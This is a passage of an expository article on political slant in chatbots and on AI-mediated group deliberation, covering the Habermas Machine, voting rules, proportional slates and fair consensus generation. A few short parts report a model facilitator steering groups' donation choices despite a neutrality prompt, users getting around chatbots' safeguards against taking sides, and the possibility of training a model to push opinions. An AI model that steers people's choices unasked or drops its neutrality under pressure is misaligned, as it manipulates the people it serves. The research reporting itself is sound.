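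The model's lean could matter more in some situations than the low average suggests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day touched on politics. In judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters in these contests may have few other sources to check the answer against.

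Princeton researchers came closer to ordinary use by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how a browser extension sent political questions through the accounts of 167 people in five states with close Senate races. Before the election, in a similar group of 160, ChatGPT named the candidate who better fit the user's priorities in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%). Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats.

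The increase may have little to do with training. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). After the election, none did. The change in wording from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" could also have made a direct answer seem more harmless. Even so, 94.5% of answers after the election named nobody. The 80% one-sided rate in the Post's test of GPT-5.5 is far higher than the remaining 5.5%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because naming a candidate is a stricter criterion than giving arguments for only one side.

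The Princeton researchers also compared answers with and without ChatGPT's memory of the user. In the first round, personalised answers were more aligned with the user's own politics. In the second, the tilt towards the user's party was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The results are preliminary, and two judge models rated the slant. If the tilt is real, comparing opposing users can miss this bias, because a model that flatters Democrats and Republicans equally treats both sides the same while giving each user a less balanced picture.

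### What the spread between models shows

The Post's results suggest that language models trained on text from the internet don't have to give left-leaning answers. With the same questions and word limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than five times as often as GPT-5.5. Google's choices in building the model probably explain much of that difference. These could include the training data, the ratings used in later training, or a specific rule for political topics, but the test can't show which of them mattered.

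A developer's intentions don't guarantee a model's political leaning. Gab wanted its chatbot, Arya, to be conservative, but half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but it still leaned slightly left overall. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as its competitors, or even on their models' output. A developer that starts with a model trained this way has to change its answers on thousands of topics, and a few written principles may not affect all of them.

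Changing a model's position on one topic may be easier. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, matching Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened deliberately, though the match alone doesn't prove it. A company that can reward a model for balance could also reward it for expressing a particular opinion, and users would see the model's answers but not how it was trained.

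Prompting can reduce some of the political slant in models' answers. According to Harrison (2025), Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could give more neutral answers when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. Prompts can also make models take sides. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that users could easily get around the safeguards against taking sides in all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

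Users can run their own small paired test by asking for the best case on each side of a question and comparing the answers. This would expose a refusal or an obviously thinner answer. It works less well for spotting a missing argument on a subject new to them, and it can't show what the model would have told them if they had asked only once.

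## Letting a vote choose among machine-written statements

When a developer trains a chatbot to be balanced, users can't check how the model weighed the two sides of a question. A vote is easier to check, because anyone with the ballots can repeat the count. Google DeepMind built a system around a vote and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement by reasoning together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

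### From private opinions to a group statement

A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to one another. The machine acts like a mediator who meets each of them in private, and one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
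3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. Ordinary software counts the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and software counts their rankings by the same rule.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement. The first model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group goes through both votes again.
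7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

DeepMind based both models on Chinchilla, one of its older language models. It trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on the way earlier participants had ranked statements. The predicting model gives each statement a score r for each person. Training adjusts the scores so that the chance of a person preferring statement a to statement b is

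P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, for example, the person should prefer a about 73% of the time. The predicted ballot keeps only the order of the scores, so it lists a above b whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%.

### Correct counts of predicted ballots

The system contains two votes, and only one of them uses ballots that people filled in.

| What has to be settled | Who or what settles it |
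|---|---|
| Which statements are available | Drafting model |
| How each person would rank the 16 candidates | Predicting model |
| Which candidate wins the simulated vote | Code |
| How each person ranks the finalists | Participants |
| Which finalist wins | Code |
| How the critiques change the text | Drafting model |

The code guarantees that every ballot has the same weight, but it can't check whether a predicted ballot is right. Suppose three people in a group of five prefer statement A to statement B, and the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers B. B then wins the simulated vote by three to two, and a recount wouldn't reveal the error. In a group of sixty that favours A by 40 to 20, the model would have to make the same mistake about eleven of the forty to change the winner. Large groups are therefore safer from scattered errors, but not from errors the model makes about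 everyone of a certain kind.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss this risk in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They write that a fair system has to predict everyone's ranking equally well, and that language models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, or asking a person for more detail when the model is uncertain. Participants could also write insincere opinions to influence the result, and Tessler and colleagues call for more research on how well this tactic would work.

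The second vote corrects some mistakes, since people rank the finalists themselves. It can't bring back a candidate that lost the simulated vote because of a wrong prediction, or add one that the drafting model never wrote. The drafting model therefore has considerable control over what people can vote on, which is one reason other researchers have tried applying a rule to each word of a statement instead.

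Despite these weaknesses, the simulated vote seems to be the most valuable part of the system. The 2026 paper reports tests that removed one component at a time, in which the vote contributed most to the statements' high endorsement. Because DeepMind had trained the small predicting model on people's rankings, it also did better than a prompted large general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, though a newer general-purpose model might do better.

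### How the Schulze method counts rankings

Both votes use the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze described in a 2011 paper. It starts by comparing the statements two at a time. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Sometimes none does, as with these nine ballots:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

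Statement A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The results form a cycle, so whichever statement wins, a majority prefers another.

The method resolves this by comparing chains of wins. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, measured by the number of people on the winning side. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6. The chain from B to A runs through C, with wins of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5 and A ranks above B. The chain from A to C runs through B and has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above C. A therefore wins the vote, and the method has in effect set aside C's win over A, the narrowest of the three results.

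Tessler and colleagues chose a voting method that has independence of clones, which means that near-identical candidates don't split the vote. This matters when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose it drafts three similar statements about cost and one about privacy for the group of sixty. The forty people who care most about cost split their first choices 14, 13 and 13, while all fifteen who care about privacy put the privacy statement first. If only first choices counted, the privacy statement could win with 15 votes. Under the Schulze method, if the forty rank all three cost statements above the privacy statement, each cost statement beats it by at least 40 to 20, so one of them wins.

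### Why a fair count still favours the majority

Suppose the model writes one statement for each value, and 40 people rank the cost statement first, 15 the privacy statement and five the access statement. The cost statement beats each of the others by at least 40 to 20, so no chain of wins can lead from another statement back to it. It is therefore elected whatever people's second choices are.

The result doesn't meet the standard of equal balance, even though the count is correct and every ballot has equal weight. It also fails the proportional standard, because two-thirds of the group chose the whole text. If the group split the same way in ten votes, the forty in the majority could win all ten.

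The minority does better if the winning statement covers its concerns too. That depends on what the model drafts and what the majority is willing to support. Suppose there are two candidates, and the predicting model estimates each person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each of the 40 (cost) | Each of the 15 (privacy) | Each of the 5 (access) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 9 | 3 | 1 | 6.8 |
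| All three values | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.6 |

The forty prefer the first statement, so it wins the ranked vote 40 to 20. It also has the higher average score. The second would win under an egalitarian rule, which compares only the scores of the least satisfied person, because its lowest score is 5 and the first statement's is 1. Software can apply this form of balance as reliably as it applies the Schulze method.

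DeepMind tried several such rules in a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine, from giving everyone's score the same weight to counting only the person who agreed least. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues justify preferring rankings by arguing that scores are meaningful only if one person's 5 can be compared with another's, and that a participant could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid this problem, but they discard the information that the five dislike the first statement far more than the forty dislike the second. Organisers can choose either kind of rule, and the code will then enforce that standard of balance.

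### Did people prefer the machine's statements?

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay if the group preferred their statements. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critiques or revisions. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

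The machine's statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. But after adjusting for length, the researchers still found that participants agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. The mediators were amateurs, so the result can't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The article's opening summary also lists higher ratings for perceived fairness, but its results section reports no significant difference in whether a statement summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence of better writing than of better balance.

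Critiques improved the statements in the participants' judgment. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine produced some of the new statements without receiving the critiques. The groups ranked those statements lower.

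### Less division within groups

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

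People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so seeing other views does not fully explain the change. But the change may come from mediation in general rather than from using a machine. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

Less division can also mean that the minority gave way. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. Overall, opinion moved towards the majority. The researchers found no relationship between how far people moved and how many of the statements they saw leaned towards the majority.

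### Minority views before and after critiques

To measure how much weight a statement gave each side, the researchers turned the texts into numbers with an embedding model. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would match a statement's position on the line.

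Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on this line and the minority's average 0.2. If the minority has weight w, the statement's position is

0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w

With a weight of 0.29, the statement falls at about 0.63, and with equal weights it falls at 0.5.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29, so those statements were proportional by this measure. In the revised statements, the minority's weight rose to 0.36, about a third of the way from proportional balance to equal weight for the two sides.

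The counting rule was the same in both rounds, so this extra weight came from the critiques and the way the model used them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people in the minority criticised the first statement and the model then revised it towards their views. A different drafting model might respond less to such critiques, and no rule in the code would prevent that.

The measure also captures only one aspect of representation. A vague statement in the middle of the line could score as a compromise while leaving out the minority's main argument. The positions of people's written opinions on the line had a 0.64 correlation with their own ratings of the question, so the line captures something about their stance, but it can't show whether a statement mentions the ramp someone asked for. Because the measure divides people into two sides, it would have to be extended for the sixty people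 and their three values.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the researchers had the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, the programme had no expert testimony.

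Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and division fell again. On five of the nine questions, there was also some evidence that opinions across the whole assembly moved in one direction:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
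| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change at all.

When many separate groups move the same way, the model may have nudged them all. The researchers therefore tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the statements leaned that way. They found a slight tendency that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This supports their conclusion that bias in the model did not drive the shifts, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. A stronger test would be to give the same questions to similar groups with human mediators and see whether they reached the same positions.

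The machine has also been tried only with groups of about five. For 1,000 residents, the 2026 paper proposes 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. Residents could inspect the text at every level, but a small minority's view could be lost at the first. If the sixty people sat at six tables of ten, any given table would probably have only one of the five who need access, or none.

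### Is agreement the right goal?

Some political theorists object to the system's aim more than to its accuracy. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the designers have misread Habermas. Habermas thought people who deliberate have to be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their views. But he did not think agreement was the purpose of deliberation, and he later called consensus "unattainable", so a discussion can be good even if it ends in clearer disagreement.

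Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other. They write opinions, which the machine treats as preferences to satisfy, when deliberation should let people work out what their preferences ought to be. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, similarly questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce, and how inclusive it is. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, concludes from such criticism that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace how their contributions shaped the text and challenge the result.

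In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer that "common ground" is looser than consensus and consists of claims that people accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement can describe where the group agrees and disagrees, and so set the agenda for the next discussion. People may also accept an outcome because the process was fair, even if they dislike the outcome itself. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that participants can revise or reject, and say the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

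This answers the claim that the machine has to hide disagreement. It describes less convincingly how the machine picks a statement, because the predicting model still ranks candidates by how much each person is likely to agree with them. A statement that describes a disagreement honestly wins only if people rank it above a pleasant but vague one. The count also produces a winner even if everybody dislikes all 16 candidates. Organisers could fix this second problem in code by adding "none of these" to the ballot.

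The authors concede that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy because participants never meet, although it also protects them from social pressure. They say it is still unclear whether a group needs trust and empathy to carry out what it has agreed.

### When a model joins the conversation

A more recent experiment let people talk directly to each other, with a model as facilitator and no vote on machine-written statements. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups of three divide real donations totalling $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members individually divided money among three of the charities, chatted by text for five minutes, and then individually divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

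The first experiment had 204 participants and compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second had 675 and compared two styles of facilitation by Gemini with no facilitator at all. One style concentrated on summarising the discussion, and the other on problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement. (The total of 879 counts some people twice, since only 846 individuals took part.)

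Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarising facilitator and 7.1 with the other. At least half the groups without a facilitator reached the maximum score after talking, which left little room for improvement. The study therefore can't show whether a facilitator would help a group with a deeper conflict.

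Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. The transcripts don't support that impression. Turns were divided about as unevenly as without a facilitator, and the three people together wrote 14 messages per round instead of 15. They also felt no better heard, rating this 4.4 out of 5 with each facilitator and 4.5 without one.

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-focused facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. A charity receives a third of a three-way budget on average, so the larger shift is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis after looking at all nine charities, so it needs confirming in another experiment. Both differences were statistically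 significant (p < 0.001), but people in the same group influence one another, and a test that treats them as independent would overstate the certainty.

Both prompts called the facilitator neutral and told it not to suggest how to split the money. The researchers think it influenced the groups by repeating participants' own proposals, which could make an unusual split seem like the natural starting point. One conversation from the first experiment, where the prompt had no such instruction, shows how this can happen. One person gave a charity for orphans 20%, and another gave it nothing but said they could change their mind. Gemini restated the split that gave the orphans nothing and asked several times whether everyone was comfortable with it, and all three agreed. They had favoured the animal charities from the start, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

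The agreement measure could not have revealed this steering, because a group can agree as fully on 20% as on 0%. Parisi and colleagues detected it only because they recorded what each group chose and had groups without a facilitator for comparison.

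## Writing and selecting statements under rules with proofs

The Schulze method elects one statement, so the forty people who care most about cost can win every vote. A group that publishes several statements can use some of them to represent its smaller camps. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a procedure that writes such a slate and proved that every like-minded camp above a certain size gets a place on it. The proof assumes that a language model can do two jobs perfectly, so the researchers also measured how well GPT-4o does them.

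### Balanced justified representation

The standard that the slate has to meet is called balanced justified representation. There are n people and k places on the slate, and each person would give any statement a rating for how well it captures their view. Everyone is assigned to one statement on the slate, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down if that isn't a whole number). The slate meets the standard if some such assignment leaves no group with a valid objection. A group has a valid objection if three things are true:

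- It has at least n/k members.
- There is a statement that every member would rate at some level ϑ or higher.
- Every member rates their assigned statement below ϑ.

The statement in the objection can be anything a person or model could write, so the standard also covers views missing from a model's drafts. A vote among those drafts can't help people who hold such views.

An older standard, justified representation, does not require the balanced assignment. In the group of sixty, one statement on cost would satisfy all forty people who care about it, so a slate with one statement on cost, one on privacy and four on access would pass. The balanced version rejects that slate because only ten people can be assigned to each statement, and thirty of the forty would be assigned statements on other topics.

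Other proportional standards add up a person's ratings over the whole slate. Fish and colleagues avoid this because it rewards vague statements. For example, a slate for two people might have room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two vague statements 2 each. The vague pair gives each person a total of 4, and the specific pair gives each a total of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the specific pair because it gives each person a statement they rate 3.

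The common level ϑ is needed because, if a group could object whenever all its members preferred some other statement to their own, every possible slate might face an objection. Fish and colleagues show this with an example of six people whose preferences run in circles, like the ballots for A, B and C in the Schulze example.

### Building the slate one statement at a time

The procedure relies on two kinds of request to a model, which the researchers call queries. A generative query asks for a statement that a given number of people would rate as highly as possible. A discriminative query asks how one person would rate one statement. For sixty people and six places, the procedure works like this:

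1. The model writes the statement whose tenth-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Software adds the statement to the slate.
3. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate it.
4. Software assigns the ten people with the highest predicted ratings to the statement and removes them from the pool.
5. The steps repeat until the slate has six statements.

No group can object to the result. Suppose ten or more people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher. Each of them eventually leaves the pool, so consider the round in which the first one leaves. The whole group was still in the pool when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they all like, and at least ten people would have rated it 5 or higher. The model wrote the statement with the highest possible tenth-highest rating, so that rating must be at least 5. The person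 who left was among the ten who rated the chosen statement highest, so they rated it at least 5. At least one member of the group is therefore satisfied, and the objection fails. The same argument works for any other rating level.

### Six statements for sixty people

Suppose people rate statements from 0 to 6, giving 6 to a statement about their own value and 1 to a statement about either of the others. In each of the first five rounds, the procedure can find ten people who would all give the same statement a 6, so it produces four statements on cost and one on privacy. The four cost statements can differ if the forty people who value cost disagree about how to save money, but the slate may contain the same statement four times if they agree completely.

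Ten people remain for the last place, five who care about privacy and five who care about access. Half of them would give a 1 to a statement about privacy alone. If all ten would give a 4 to a statement that covers both values, the procedure chooses it, because this round compares statements by their tenth-highest rating, which is the lowest of the ten.

The standard guarantees less than this. Ten members of a like-minded group are enough to object, so at most nine can end up with a statement they rate poorly. At least 31 of the forty must therefore have a statement on cost, which takes four statements, and at least six of the fifteen must have one on privacy, which takes one. The five who need access are too few to object, so the standard guarantees them nothing. A slate with four statements on cost, one on privacy and one on access passes, and so does a slate with four on cost, two on privacy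 and none on access, as both did under proportional balance.

The five people in the smallest group can still have a claim if others are willing to share a statement with them, but they may get nothing otherwise. A slate with five statements on cost and one on privacy would assign a cost statement to five privacy supporters and all five access supporters. If all ten would rate a joint statement higher, they can object together.

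The guarantee also requires the model to consider enough people at once. If it could consider only eight of the sixty at a time, it might keep writing statements that please only those eight. Six such statements would satisfy at most 48 people, even if all sixty would have approved a different statement. Fish and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They also prove that random samples are enough, with high probability, if opinions vary in a limited number of ways. The sample size then doesn't have to grow with the population, so the method could in principle serve a whole country.

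### What GPT-4o could and could not do

GPT-4o received a participant's answers to a survey on abortion and their ratings of four example statements, with reasons, and predicted their rating of a fifth on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

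That is much better than the roughly two in three that DeliberationJudge's correlation implied, although the tasks differed. GPT-4o also had far more information to work with. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, while people who reply to a consultation may write a sentence or two.

Writing the best statement for a given number of people was harder. When the researchers asked for this in a single prompt, GPT-4o didn't adjust the statement properly to the number they specified. It struggled to work out which people could agree with one another, but it wrote good statements when told whom to write for.

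Fish and colleagues therefore moved part of the job into code. GPT-4o rated how well each participant fitted 50 short descriptions, such as an aspect of the issue that mattered to someone, and software used these ratings to sort similar people into clusters. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each cluster, and the procedure kept the one with the best predicted ratings. In a test on 1,000 random groups of four, the best of four generated statements had a higher minimum rating than any of the four members' own statements 79% of the time. These ratings were also predicted, because the participants never saw the generated statements.

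### A trial on abortion policy

The August 2024 trial did use people's own ratings. The procedure produced five statements from the answers of 100 US residents. Another 100 residents rated these and five that GPT-4o had written from the same answers, using a single prompt that asked for a slate. Both samples matched the population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election.

For each of the two slates, the researchers assigned twenty people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

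| Rating of the assigned statement | Procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of the 100 participants, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by their statement, compared with 78 for the single prompt. The procedure's lead is small, so most of the success may come from having five statements and assigning each person to a suitable one. Participants gave the ten statements an average rating of only 2.74, since people on each side of the issue dislike much of what the other side believes. Nobody was asked whether the slate as a whole was fair.

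Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. This split roughly matches a national poll in which 63% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases.

Fish and colleagues also tested each slate for objections, using the statements on the other slate as alternatives. A valid objection needed twenty people. The largest group they found objecting to the procedure's slate had five people, and the largest objecting to the single prompt's slate had nine. Neither slate failed this test, though other statements could have attracted more support. The five who objected to the procedure's slate all gave the top rating to a statement that called for making abortion a crime in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement they had been assigned. Like the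 five people who need access, they were too few to be entitled to a statement on the slate.

### Sharing out words instead of places

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), the successor to a paper with the same main title, changed the earlier method by limiting the slate's total length instead of the number of statements and by allowing for mistakes by the model.

With a limit of 120 words for the group of sixty, each person has a claim to two words, so the forty have 80 words, the fifteen 30 and the five 10. Ten words are enough for "Add a ramp, large-print forms and a quiet waiting room." If such a statement is missing and all five would rate it above the ones they were assigned, they can now object on their own. A small group no longer needs n/k members if its statement fits within its share of the words.

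The standard is still proportional. Boehmer and colleagues describe ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. A slate that gave each opinion the same number of words would make the group look evenly split, so their rule gives the majority opinion 90% of the words.

The procedure first looks for statements that people would give the highest rating. Longer statements need more supporters. When a statement has enough, software adds it to the slate, assigns the required number of supporters to it, and removes them from the pool. When no more statements qualify, the procedure accepts a slightly lower rating and searches again. It continues until everyone has been assigned to a statement.

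Four numbers describe the model's mistakes:

| Symbol | Type of error |
|---|---|
| β | How far a predicted rating can be from the real one |
| γ | The share of the highest possible number of supporters that a generated statement is sure to reach |
| δ | How far those supporters' ratings can fall short of the requested level |
| μ | The share of the permitted length within which the model effectively searches |

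Boehmer and colleagues included μ because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed. For a perfect model, β and δ are 0, and γ and μ are 1. With an imperfect model, a group can be sure of its claim only if the group is 1/(γμ) times the usual size and all its members rate the missing statement more than 2β + δ levels above the one they were given. The prediction error, β, counts twice because the model can underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it gets. The researchers prove that no procedure using these queries can improve on 2β + δ.

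Suppose β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. The size requirement rises by a factor of 1/0.72, or 1.39, so a ten-word statement needs seven supporters instead of five. The five who need access would be guaranteed a claim only to a statement of up to six words, and only if they all rated it more than two levels above their assigned statements, which is a lot on a scale with six or seven levels. β also has to cover the largest prediction error. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion survey was 0.93, so its largest must have been higher. The theorem therefore guarantees little in practice, although the slates in the simulations were much better than the worst case it allows.

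### Testing PROSE

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is the working version of this method. It uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query and needs only a piece of text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a 160-word limit, and on suggestions from 41 residents for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a 164-word limit.

They compared it with four other methods. One was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length, as in the original approach. Another sorted people into clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. The other two each used a single prompt, one with everyone's text and the other with only the topic. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people were predicted to give their assigned statement.

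| Data | PROSE | Five statements | Clusters | Prompt with texts | Prompt with topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.11 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 3.02 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first on all four, and most of its leads were statistically significant. On the obesity reviews, its leads over the version with five statements and over the prompt with only the topic were not. The topic-only prompt even beat the one that included the reviews, so giving a model everyone's opinions doesn't ensure that it uses them well.

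The researchers also took 100 statements that PROSE had generated while building its slates and checked how many would give some group a valid objection to a finished slate. Between 5% and 19% did for PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 65% for slates from the single prompt with everyone's text. A slate that met the standard would have none, so PROSE reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

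GPT-4o, rather than people, scored these slates. It used a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be scored by the measure it had optimised. The two prompts' predictions had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent. But both sets of predictions were meant to match the same people's ratings, so at least one set can't be very accurate.

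PROSE also took 31 to 65 minutes per slate and processed 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens. That is acceptable for a consultation but not for a chatbot that has to reply at once. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly finds that a slate method built on the same two kinds of query is representative but not scalable enough to use while a model is answering.

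### Who controls the agenda?

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that these methods give the model a new form of agenda control. In an ordinary vote, whoever draws up the list of options has power over the result. A model asked for a statement everyone can accept has similar power because it decides which points to include and what to trade off, even though open-ended text was supposed to remove that power. The Habermas Machine applies its voting rule only after a model has written the candidate statements. Fish and colleagues ask the model to maximise a rating, then assume in their proof that it has done so.

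Blair and Larson instead apply the rule while the text is being written. They represent each participant by a copy of a language model prompted with that person's opinion. When the copy gives a possible next token a high probability, they take it as a sign that the person would like the sentence to continue that way. They multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a statement to get the statement's value for that person.

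In their example, one person wants to "go solar" and another to "go nuclear". The statement begins with "We should", and the possible continuations form a tree. Both people's models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. For the next part, the solar supporter's model gives "with a diverse portfolio" a probability of 0.8 and "prioritizing solar" 0.7, while the nuclear supporter's model gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The statement ending "with a diverse portfolio" is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the solar supporter and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the nuclear supporter.

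| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The numbers are only illustrative, since some of the probabilities at a single branch add up to more than 1. An egalitarian rule picks the diverse portfolio.

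### A lottery that no group can improve on

Blair and Larson also propose drawing the statement at random from a carefully chosen lottery. If p is the lottery and Uᵢ(p) is its average value to person i, they choose

p* = argmax over p of U₁(p) × U₂(p) × … × Uₙ(p)

This product is called Nash welfare. It falls to zero if anyone gets nothing, so it protects people with little support, but it also accounts for how many people benefit.

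In the example, the diverse portfolio is best for both people and gets all the probability. Without that option, the product is highest when the lottery gives the statement prioritizing solar a 31% chance and the one on nuclear power a 69% chance. The average value is then 0.29 for the solar supporter and 0.46 for the nuclear supporter.

This lottery is in the core, which means that no group could do better with its fair share of the probability. A group S of the n people can block a lottery p if there is another lottery p′ for which

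(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member, with at least one member strictly better off. One person out of two has half the probability to spend. The solar supporter could use it to get 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, which is less than 0.29. The nuclear supporter could get 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, which is less than 0.46. Neither can block the lottery. If the group had simply chosen nuclear power, the solar supporter would have received 0.20 and could have blocked it.

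The best lottery is always in the core, an older result with a short proof. Each person has a ratio, which is the value they get from some other lottery divided by the value they get from the best one. The average ratio over all n people can't be more than 1, because otherwise moving a little probability to the other lottery would raise the product. For a group S to block the best lottery, each member's ratio would have to be at least n/|S|, and at least one member's would have to be higher. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than n, so the average over everyone would be more than 1, which is impossible.

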